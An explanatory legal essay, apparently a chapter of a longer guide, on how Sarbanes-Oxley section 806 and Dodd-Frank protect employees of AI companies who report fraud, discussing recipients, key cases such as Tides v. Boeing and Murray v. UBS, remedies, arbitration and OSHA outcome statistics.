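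In *Digital Realty v. Somers*, the employee's best argument was that Dodd-Frank forbids retaliation for disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley requires or protects, and Sarbanes-Oxley protects internal reports. The SEC had adopted the same view in a 2011 rule. Covington's *In Digital Realty, the Supreme Court Hands the SEC a Big Loss* (2018) lists the appeals courts on each side. The Fifth Circuit had required a report to the SEC, and the Second and Ninth Circuits had not.

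The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Somers in February 2018, because Congress had defined the word "whistleblower" and judges had to follow the definition. Justice Ginsburg summarized the condition Congress imposed as "tell the SEC" (Courthouse News). *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (Vanatko, 2018) explains that the Court still saw a purpose in the reference to Sarbanes-Oxley. The reference protects someone who reports both to the SEC and inside the company, and whose employer retaliates for the internal report. The Court expected this to be common, since about 80% of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2016 had reported internally first.

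That figure also suggests how many people the ruling could harm. If most whistleblowers report inside the company first, some will lose their jobs before they report to the SEC.

### One employee under both laws

Suppose an engineer at a listed AI company emails her manager on February 1 that the annual report describes a safety test the company never ran. She tells nobody else, and the company fires her on March 1 for sending the email.

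Her manager is a listed recipient under section 806, so she has until August 28 to file a complaint with OSHA. She has no claim under Dodd-Frank, however good her evidence is. Writing to the SEC on March 2 would not give her one, because she was not yet a whistleblower under that law when the company dismissed her. If she had written to the SEC on February 10, she would have had both claims, even if the company dismissed her only because of the e-mail to her manager.

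The table shows how the answer changes with the person she tells before the dismissal, assuming that she meets every other requirement.

| Whom she tells | Section 806 | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Only her manager | Yes | No |
| Only the SEC | Yes | Yes |
| Her manager and the SEC | Yes | Yes |
| Only the FBI or a senator | Yes | No |
| Only a newspaper | No | No |

An Apple engineer told his supervisors that a fellow engineer was embezzling money. An internal investigation confirmed it, but Apple dismissed the engineer who had reported it. In 2013 a California court rejected his Dodd-Frank claim because he had never reported to the SEC, according to Zuckerman Law's *2016 Annual Update on the Whistleblower Provisions of SOX* (2016).

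Dodd-Frank is broader than section 806 in one way, because its ban on retaliation applies to any "employer", whether or not the company has listed its shares. An OpenAI employee who writes to the SEC about fraud on OpenAI's investors may therefore have a claim under Dodd-Frank but not under section 806.

The US Chamber of Commerce supported the narrow definition because it expected fewer lawsuits. But as Vanatko notes, commentators pointed out that the ruling encourages employees to go straight to the SEC when they might otherwise have let the company fix the problem first. An employee who wants the protection of both laws has a good reason to write to her manager and the SEC on the same day.

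### Whom to tell inside an AI company

A report to an employee's own manager counts even when the manager is involved in the wrongdoing. In a 2013 case about a company that made software for toll roads, a vice president told the company's president that a plan to use two sets of overhead costs in a bid "may even be illegal". The company argued that telling a wrongdoer about his own wrongdoing isn't whistleblowing. The New York judge disagreed, because section 806 makes no such exception and the company's rule would help dishonest managers silence their staff. An AI researcher whose manager deleted failed tests can therefore report this to that manager, though it may be unwise to tell only that manager.

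A recipient who is not the employee's supervisor must have authority to investigate or stop misconduct. Zuckerman Law cites a 2005 decision in which an executive spoke to a chief operating officer of equal rank. The judge held that this was enough because the operating officer had authority to investigate securities violations.

The lead of an employee's own safety team is normally her supervisor. The lead of another safety team is a less certain choice, because section 806 refers to misconduct and that lead may have wide authority to investigate models but none to investigate colleagues. A lead who can block a release has a better claim to be someone who can "terminate misconduct", at least if the release would make a statement to investors false. An officer the company has chosen to receive reports of safety policy breaches would be a safer choice than either.

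**The legal department.** The general counsel, to whom the Van Asdales reported, and compliance lawyers almost certainly count, because their work includes investigating possible violations. A junior lawyer who handles only patents or leases might not have the necessary authority. All these lawyers represent the company, not the employee.

A report to a board committee may be protected. The principal accounting officer of a bank in Puerto Rico wrote to its audit committee that he expected inaccurate financial reports, and in 2014 a federal judge held that the letter could qualify. Sarbanes-Oxley also requires the audit committees of listed companies to accept confidential, anonymous complaints from employees about accounting. A board's safety committee should count too if it can order an investigation, but a panel of outside advisers that only offers opinions might not.

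**An anonymous hotline.** OSHA's guide gives the example of a man who told managers and an ethics hotline that his unit was overbilling clients. An employee who stays completely anonymous is harder to punish, but will also find retaliation harder to prove, because the employee must show that the company knew or suspected who made the report. In the Lockheed Martin case, a human resources executive filed an anonymous complaint on behalf of the communications director who had raised the problem. When the accused vice president asked who was responsible, the director admitted telling human resources "a few things". The director then received a lower rating and lost her title and her office. She won, but her admission was a large part of her evidence that the company knew.

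When an employee reports misconduct in a company-wide chat, most of the colleagues who read the post are not listed recipients. She can still argue that she gave the information to her manager if the manager was in the channel and read it, since section 806 doesn't require a private conversation. If the company fires her because of the post, somebody with the power to fire her must have seen it, and that person probably also has authority to deal with misconduct. The company would reply that it fired her for circulating confidential information to thousands of people who had no need for it. She can avoid most of this argument by sending the same text to her manager first.

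It makes little difference whether the recipient already knows about the problem. In *Allen v. Department of Labor* (2008), a Labor Department judge rejected the argument that a report must tell the company something new. The employee still lost, partly because the company was already working on a solution, which made it unreasonable to suspect fraud.

### Reports that are part of the job

Many AI safety employees are paid to find and report problems. An employer may argue that reporting a problem is therefore part of their job and not whistleblowing.

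The argument has succeeded under other laws. In 2005 the Sixth Circuit rejected a federal prosecutor's claim under environmental statutes because investigating environmental crimes was his duty. In 2007 a Labor Department judge applied similar reasoning to section 806 and ruled against an internal auditor at Morgan Stanley. The Administrative Review Board rejected that reasoning in the auditor's case in 2010.

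Courts have since followed the Board. The chief risk officer of the insurer Navigators said she had warned her superiors that the company's risk assessments greatly understated the danger to its assets. Navigators argued that reporting risks was "part and parcel of her job". In 2014 a New York judge relied on the Board's view to reject that argument. Such reliance is less secure after *Loper Bright*, but a Connecticut judge had reached the same result in 2012 from the statute itself, which doesn't require a report to go beyond the employee's assigned duties. His reading also makes practical sense, because the employer's rule would let an AI company dismiss its testing team for reporting a fraud, but not a receptionist who overheard them and reported it too.

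Safety staff have more difficulty showing that a routine report was about wrongdoing. If a tester's weekly spreadsheet shows only that a model gave dangerous answers in 40 of 100 attempts, she has reported a danger but no deception. If she adds that the company's annual report gives the figure as 2 in 100, she has also reported a possible violation.

### When a contractor's employee tells the client

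After *Lawson*, an employee of a private evaluation firm can have a claim if the firm dismisses her for reporting fraud by a listed lab. She may want to report the fraud to the lab's compliance officer, who can look into it. But the statute refers to a person "working for the employer", which, read literally, doesn't include that officer, because her employer is the evaluation firm.

Her position is stronger if someone at the lab supervises her. The staffing agency's employee on the Microsoft team could argue that, whoever pays him, the Microsoft manager who sets his tasks has "supervisory authority over the employee". A tester who visits the lab twice a year could not make that argument.

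She could also argue that the literal reading makes little sense after *Lawson*. The Supreme Court wanted contractors' employees to be able to expose fraud at public companies, and a company's own investigators are among the people best placed to stop it. A court might accept this argument, but the wording leaves real doubt. She could remove the doubt about the recipient by also sending the report to her own manager or the SEC.

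### The Boeing auditors and the press

Matthew Neumann and Nicholas Tides joined Boeing in January 2007 to audit its computer controls, which help keep its financial reports accurate. They soon complained to managers that outside contractors were both designing and auditing the controls. They also believed unauthorised users could change the audit ratings in Boeing's software.

A reporter from the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* contacted both men in April. Neither replied at first, because they hoped to solve the problem internally. Neumann talked to her in late May when she came to his home, and Tides sent her work e-mails and internal documents in July, after a poor performance review. The newspaper published its article, "Computer security faults put Boeing at risk", on July 17. Boeing had been monitoring the men's computers and e-mail. It dismissed them that autumn for giving company information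 to outsiders.

The auditors argued that section 806 also protects people who "cause information to be provided" to a listed recipient. They said a leak to a reporter may do this, because members of Congress and regulators read newspapers.

Judge Barry Silverman (2011), in *Tides v. The Boeing Co*, called this reading "boundless" because almost any disclosure to anyone might eventually reach a regulator, so the list of recipients would have no effect. He compared section 806 with the Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects federal employees who make "any disclosure" of certain kinds of wrongdoing. Courts have applied that Act to leaks to the press. Congress could have used the same words in section 806 but did not.

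The Whistleblowers Blog's *Ninth Circuit Denies Protection for Going to the Media* criticised the court for ignoring its earlier discrimination cases, one of which had protected an employee's press conference. The criticism isn't very strong, because discrimination law protects people who oppose an unlawful practice and doesn't list whom they must tell. According to Arnold's *SOX Whistleblower Protections Do Not Extend to Employees Disclosing Information*, the Supreme Court declined to hear the auditors' case in October 2011. The Ninth Circuit's decision binds federal trial courts in California and Washington State, where most of the large AI developers have their headquarters.

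Silverman left open whether the clause on legal proceedings covers reports to the press. The National Whistleblowers Center had argued that it might, since the clause names no recipients, but the auditors had not raised the point themselves. An employee who made this argument would have to show that an interview assisted a case already filed or about to be filed, and few interviews do.

The auditors had complained internally to listed recipients for months. If Boeing had dismissed them for those complaints, they might well have won. An AI employee who tells a manager first and a journalist later keeps any protection for the first report, but gives the company a separate reason to dismiss them.

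### Open letters and social media

Harvard law student Ben Gantt recounts that in June 2024, nine current and former OpenAI employees published a letter accusing the company of "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence. Section 806 didn't apply to them because OpenAI was a private lab. The same letter from a listed company's employees would still have gone to the wrong audience for Section 806 protection, because it was addressed to the public.

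Some OpenAI employees also had lawyers write to the SEC, arguing that the company's nondisclosure agreements broke securities rules, according to the Institute for Law & AI. At a listed company, this second letter would have met the recipient requirement and probably the content requirement. A group can therefore campaign in public and still report separately to a federal agency.

A social media post has the same problem as an open letter. Tagging a senator probably doesn't solve it, because *Tides* requires more than a chance that the right person will see the information. An e-mail to the senator's office is a report to Congress, and the employee can send it before posting.

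### State agencies and foreign governments

Whether state agencies count depends partly on whether "Federal" applies to both kinds of agency in the phrase "a Federal regulatory or law enforcement agency". It clearly applies to regulatory agencies, but it is unclear whether it also applies to law enforcement agencies.

In *Funke v. Federal Express* (2011), the Administrative Review Board held that section 806 protected a FedEx employee who told the local police that a customer was using the company for mail fraud. Two months earlier, in *Tides*, Silverman had described the first group of recipients as "federal regulatory and law enforcement agencies", but that case didn't involve the police. The Senate committee's report supports both the reading that includes local police and the reading that is limited to federal agencies. One passage mentions "federal officials", and another lists "criminal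 investigators, federal regulators, Congress" without saying that the investigators must be federal.

Silverman's reading is more natural, and a court no longer has to defer to the Board. Even under the Board's reading, an employee could report only to a state body that enforces the law. California's attorney general would probably qualify, but the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, probably would not. A 2013 North Carolina case didn't settle the question. Two executives had reported suspected insider trading to a state agent, but the court ruled against them because they had too little evidence.

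State law fills much of this gap. California's general whistleblower statute covers reports to any government agency. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or particular colleagues. A federal trade secrets law gives employees immunity when they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official solely to report a suspected violation of law. An employee who writes to a state agency could therefore be safe from a trade secrets lawsuit but have no claim under section 806 if the company fires her for it.

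Foreign governments are not on the list under either reading. A researcher in San Francisco who writes only to the European Commission or to Britain's AI Security Institute would have to look for protection outside Sarbanes-Oxley.

### Federal bodies that test AI but don't regulate it

It is unsettled whether Sarbanes-Oxley would protect a report made to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, usually by agreement with their developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Department of Commerce. An AI safety employee may well know people at CAISI and trust them to understand a technical report.

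The case against counting CAISI is that it is neither a regulatory agency nor a law enforcement agency. In the ordinary sense of the word, a regulator makes or enforces binding rules, while CAISI produces tests and voluntary guidance. A neighbouring federal statute defines a law enforcement officer as someone with legal authority to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute offences, which doesn't describe a scientist who measures what a model can do. In *Tides*, Silverman concluded that Congress meant to protect reports to those with "the capacity or authority to act effectively on the information". CAISI can't fine a company for misleading its shareholders or order it to correct its annual report.

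The employee's best reply is that the relevant agency is the Department of Commerce. The department does regulate, since one of its bureaus controls exports of advanced chips, and section 806 doesn't say whether the "agency" is a department or one of its offices. A judge might accept this argument because employees can't be expected to study a department's internal structure before reporting. But by the same reasoning, every laboratory and statistics office in a regulating department would count as a regulatory agency, which Congress probably didn't intend.

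She might also ask CAISI to forward her report to the SEC or the FBI. If CAISI did, she would have caused a listed recipient to receive the information, much more directly than the Boeing auditors did through a newspaper. Her protection would then depend on whether an official forwarded the report, and perhaps on whether it reached the other agency before the company dismissed her.

A court would probably hold that reporting to CAISI alone does not qualify an employee for protection. An employee who wants CAISI's experts to see her evidence can send it to them and to the SEC on the same day, with an explanation of what the company told its investors.

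## Proving retaliation and what a successful employee receives

An employee of an AI company who is fired after making a qualifying report still has to file a complaint on time and prove that the company fired her because of the report. If she wins, the law aims to restore what she lost, which may be mostly shares.

### From OSHA to a jury

On March 1, the company dismissed the engineer who had reported the missing safety test. She has 180 days, until August 28, to file a complaint with OSHA. The limit was 90 days until 2010, according to the notes to the statute on govinfo. She can file by post, e-mail or telephone, and under OSHA's *Whistleblower Investigations Manual* (2022), the date of the call or postmark counts as the filing date.

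If OSHA finds for the employee, its order to reinstate her takes effect immediately, even if the company objects and asks for a hearing.

If the department has issued no final decision by September 28, 180 days after she filed, she can start again in a federal district court, unless she caused the delay in bad faith. Lawyers call this a "kick-out". Either side can then demand a jury, however small the sum. A rejection from OSHA, like the one Baig received, isn't final if she objects within 30 days. If she misses that deadline, OSHA's findings become final and she can no longer pursue the claim with the department or in court. If she later adds another company or another act of retaliation to her complaint, she has to count the 180 days separately for that claim.

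The department often needs more than 180 days, because its final decision may come only after a hearing and an appeal. OSHA reports that pending whistleblower investigations under all statutes were 151 days old on average in the year to September 2025. The agency has proposed handing its Sarbanes-Oxley cases to a new Office of Civil Rights, but that would not change the deadlines, which are in the statute.

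### The two stages of proof

In the first stage, the employee must show that, more likely than not, she made a protected report, the employer knew of it, the employer took action against her, and the report was a contributing factor in that action. The report doesn't have to be the main reason, and she doesn't have to prove that the employer's stated reason was false.

If she succeeds, the employer must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. Its account must be highly probable, not just more likely than not. Suppose jurors think there is a 65% chance that the company would have dismissed the engineer in a round of job cuts even if she had never sent the e-mail. The law sets no exact percentage, but 65% would almost certainly be too low, so she would win.

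The outcome may depend on the company's records. If in January the company listed 40 people to dismiss and she was among them, her February e-mail can't have contributed to that decision. If a manager added her name on February 10, the company will need a convincing explanation, such as proof that it used the same criteria to choose colleagues who had not complained.

### Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray joined the bank UBS in 2011 to research bonds backed by commercial mortgages and write reports for its clients. SEC rules required him to work independently of the bank's traders. In December 2011 and January 2012 he told his supervisor, Michael Schumacher, that two traders were pressing him to publish reports that supported their business. Schumacher told him to keep the traders happy.

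Schumacher had given Murray a strong performance review. But shortly before the second report, he suggested to his own boss that UBS either dismiss Murray or move him to the trading desk, where he would not have to be objective. The desk did not take him, and UBS dismissed him about a month after the second report. The bank said it was cutting costs and had eliminated thousands of jobs, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025).

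Murray won a jury verdict in Manhattan in 2017 and was awarded $903,300, plus $1.77 million for legal bills (Insurance Journal's *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Thrown Out Despite Supreme Court Win* (2025)). In 2022 the Second Circuit threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove intentional retaliation (Bloomberg Tax's *UBS Whistle-Blower Retaliation Win Overturned on Appeal* (2022)).

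The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2024. Justice Sotomayor wrote that hostility towards the whistleblower can help prove that a report contributed to a dismissal, but is not required. Employment Law Worldview's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds SOX Whistleblowers Not Required to Show Retaliatory Intent* explains that Murray's reports would have contributed to his dismissal even if UBS thought he would be happier in a job without SEC duties. Justice Alito added in a separate opinion that an employee must still show intent to discriminate, meaning that the employer treated the employee worse because of the report, whatever it felt about the report.

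Murray then lost the verdict a second time. The trial judge had told the jurors that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. By two votes to one, the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025) held that this instruction was wrong in two ways. "Tended to" might let jurors find for Murray because whistleblowing generally gets people fired, without deciding whether it got him fired. "Affect in any way" covers too much, because a report can affect how a company dismisses someone without making the dismissal more likely, such as when the company consults its lawyers first because it fears a lawsuit. Judge Michael Park wrote that the report must actually cause or help cause the dismissal.

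Judge Myrna Pérez dissented. She thought no reasonable juror would misread six words in instructions of more than 5,700 words, especially when neither side had argued that whistleblowers generally tend to get fired. The jurors had also sent the trial judge a note asking whether "UBS" meant the person who made the final decision or everyone who contributed to it. Pérez took this as a sign that they were considering the decision to dismiss Murray. She was probably right about these jurors, but Park's definition fits the statute better because section 806 forbids dismissal "because of" a report.

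The trial judge answered the note by telling the jurors to consider whether anyone who knew of the reports had affected the decision because of them. This matters to employees of large companies because, under that instruction, an engineer could prove retaliation even if the vice president who signed the list of dismissals had never heard of her e-mail, as long as the manager who proposed her name did so because of it.

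Murray, whom UBS fired in 2012, again asked the Supreme Court to review his case. He argued in his petition, *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), that eight other appeals courts use the definition the Second Circuit had rejected. The Court declined in November 2025. The trial judge ordered a full retrial on February 19, 2026, and dismissed the case on March 12 because the two sides had agreed in principle to settle, according to Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al*.

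The Ninth Circuit used the broader wording in a 2019 railway case with the same rules of proof, so an engineer in San Francisco can ask for it but a colleague in New York can't. The difference will probably change few verdicts, because most juries will simply ask whether the report helped get the person fired. An employee's lawyer in California might still prefer "caused or helped cause", which is only slightly harder to satisfy and would make a verdict safer on appeal.

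### What the employee can recover

Under Section 806, a successful employee is entitled to "all relief necessary to make the employee whole". This includes reinstatement with the same seniority, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs, expert witnesses' fees and reasonable attorney's fees. The legal fees can exceed the rest of the award, as they did in Murray's case.

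Under OSHA's manual, reinstatement is the normal remedy after a dismissal. In rare cases, for example if the job no longer exists or the two sides are extremely hostile to each other, OSHA can award future pay for a limited period instead. OSHA can also award money for emotional distress and require the employer to remove bad references from its records.

Section 806 does not provide for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the employer, though some state laws do. Unlike Dodd-Frank, Section 806 doesn't double back pay. It also doesn't give the employee a share of any penalty the government collects, but the SEC has a separate award programme for people who send it information.

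Suppose the engineer earned $320,000 a year, or $80,000 a quarter. She also had 6,000 unvested shares, which the company had promised to give her at 500 a quarter for three years if she stayed. She is out of work for two quarters, then takes a job that pays $60,000 a quarter with no shares. She wins two years after her dismissal. The company's shares traded at $100 throughout.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
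|---|---|---|
| Salary she would have earned | 8 quarters × $80,000 | $640,000 |
| Less pay from her new job | 6 quarters × $60,000 | −$360,000 |
| Shares she would have received | 8 quarters × 500 × $100 | $400,000 |
| Total before interest, legal costs and damages for distress | | $680,000 |

OSHA calculates back pay separately for the shortest periods the evidence allows. If an employee earned more from other work in one quarter than she lost in wages, her back pay for that quarter would be zero, and the excess would not reduce her award for other quarters. OSHA doesn't deduct unemployment benefits, but she must make an honest effort to find work.

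A court is less certain to compensate her fully for the shares, because section 806 doesn't mention them. The best argument for including them is that she would have received them if the company hadn't retaliated, so she isn't "whole" without them. OSHA's manual also includes lost bonuses and benefits in back pay if there is evidence of their value, and at many AI companies shares are an ordinary part of pay. The company could answer that unvested shares were only a conditional promise, and that she might have left before receiving them. That answer is weak for the 4,000 shares due before the judgment if she would probably have stayed.

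The value of the 4,000 shares could be disputed even at a listed company. If the share price had risen to $150 by the day of judgment, they would be worth $600,000. The engineer would argue for that price. The company would argue for the price on each date when she would have received shares, on the ground that she might have sold them at once. The difference could easily be as large as most of her lost salary.

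The other 2,000 shares were due after the judgment. If she returns to her job, the company can restore the original schedule. If she receives future pay instead, she would have to argue that it should include the shares. A court might find that claim too speculative because nobody knows the shares' future price or how long she would have stayed.

### Waivers and arbitration agreements

Many employers ask new staff to sign an agreement to take any dispute to a private arbitrator. In 2010 Congress amended section 806 to make such agreements unenforceable for disputes under that section if the employee signed before the dispute arose. The engineer can therefore go to OSHA and then to a jury even if she signed one when she was hired. She can still choose arbitration after the dispute arises.

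Read literally, the clause might cancel the whole arbitration agreement, even for her other claims, because it makes an agreement invalid "if the agreement requires arbitration of a dispute arising under this section". A court would more likely set the agreement aside only for the section 806 claim, since the clause appears alongside a rule about the "rights and remedies provided for in this section". She might then have to argue her state claims before an arbitrator while a jury heard the federal one.

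That neighbouring rule also prevents employees from waiving their section 806 rights through "any agreement, policy form, or condition of employment". A former employee of a listed lab could therefore complain to OSHA even after signing a promise never to criticise the company, like the one Kokotajlo refused to sign at OpenAI.

Section 806's rule against waivers must sometimes allow an employee to give up a claim, because otherwise no case could settle, and OSHA regularly approves settlements. It is less clear how the rule applies when an employee signs an agreement on the day of dismissal giving up all claims in return for severance pay, so she can't be sure that section 806 makes the agreement void.

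### How often complaints succeed

OSHA's latest breakdown by statute covers the year to September 2023, when the agency docketed 106 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, down from 235 in 2008. The table gives the results of the cases OSHA closed, some of which began in earlier years. It counts each employee separately, so three who file together appear three times, according to OSHA's *Whistleblower Docketed Cases Received*.

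| Outcome | Meaning | 2023 | 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit | OSHA found for the employee | 2 | 9 |
| Settled | The two sides signed an OSHA settlement agreement | 4 | 32 |
| Settled other | The two sides wrote their own agreement and OSHA approved it | 13 | 124 |
| Dismissed | OSHA rejected the complaint | 73 | 466 |
| Kick-out | The employee sued in federal court | 12 | 89 |
| Withdrawn | The employee dropped the complaint | 10 | 83 |
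| Total | | 114 | 803 |

The success rate depends on which cases and outcomes are counted. OSHA ruled for the employee in 2 of the 75 cases it decided in 2023, or just under 3%. It also counts settlements as positive outcomes, which raises the rate to 19 of 114 cases, or 17%. Excluding employees who withdrew or went to court, the rate is 19 of 92, or 21%.

The higher rates may exaggerate employees' success, because the figures don't show what employees received in settlements. An employer may pay a small sum to end a weak complaint, and an employee with a strong complaint may accept too little because they need the money. OSHA also leaves complaints that it closes at screening out of these figures. Across all statutes, it received 14,125 complaints in the year to September 2025 and docketed only 3,352.

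But the lowest rate understates the chances of an employee with good evidence. The dismissals include complaints that were filed late or whose filers stopped replying to the investigator, and a judge can still rule for an employee after OSHA rejects the complaint. Employees with strong cases may also be the most likely to settle early or to hire a lawyer and go to court. If a case settles years after reaching federal court, as Murray's did, OSHA counts it only as a kick-out.
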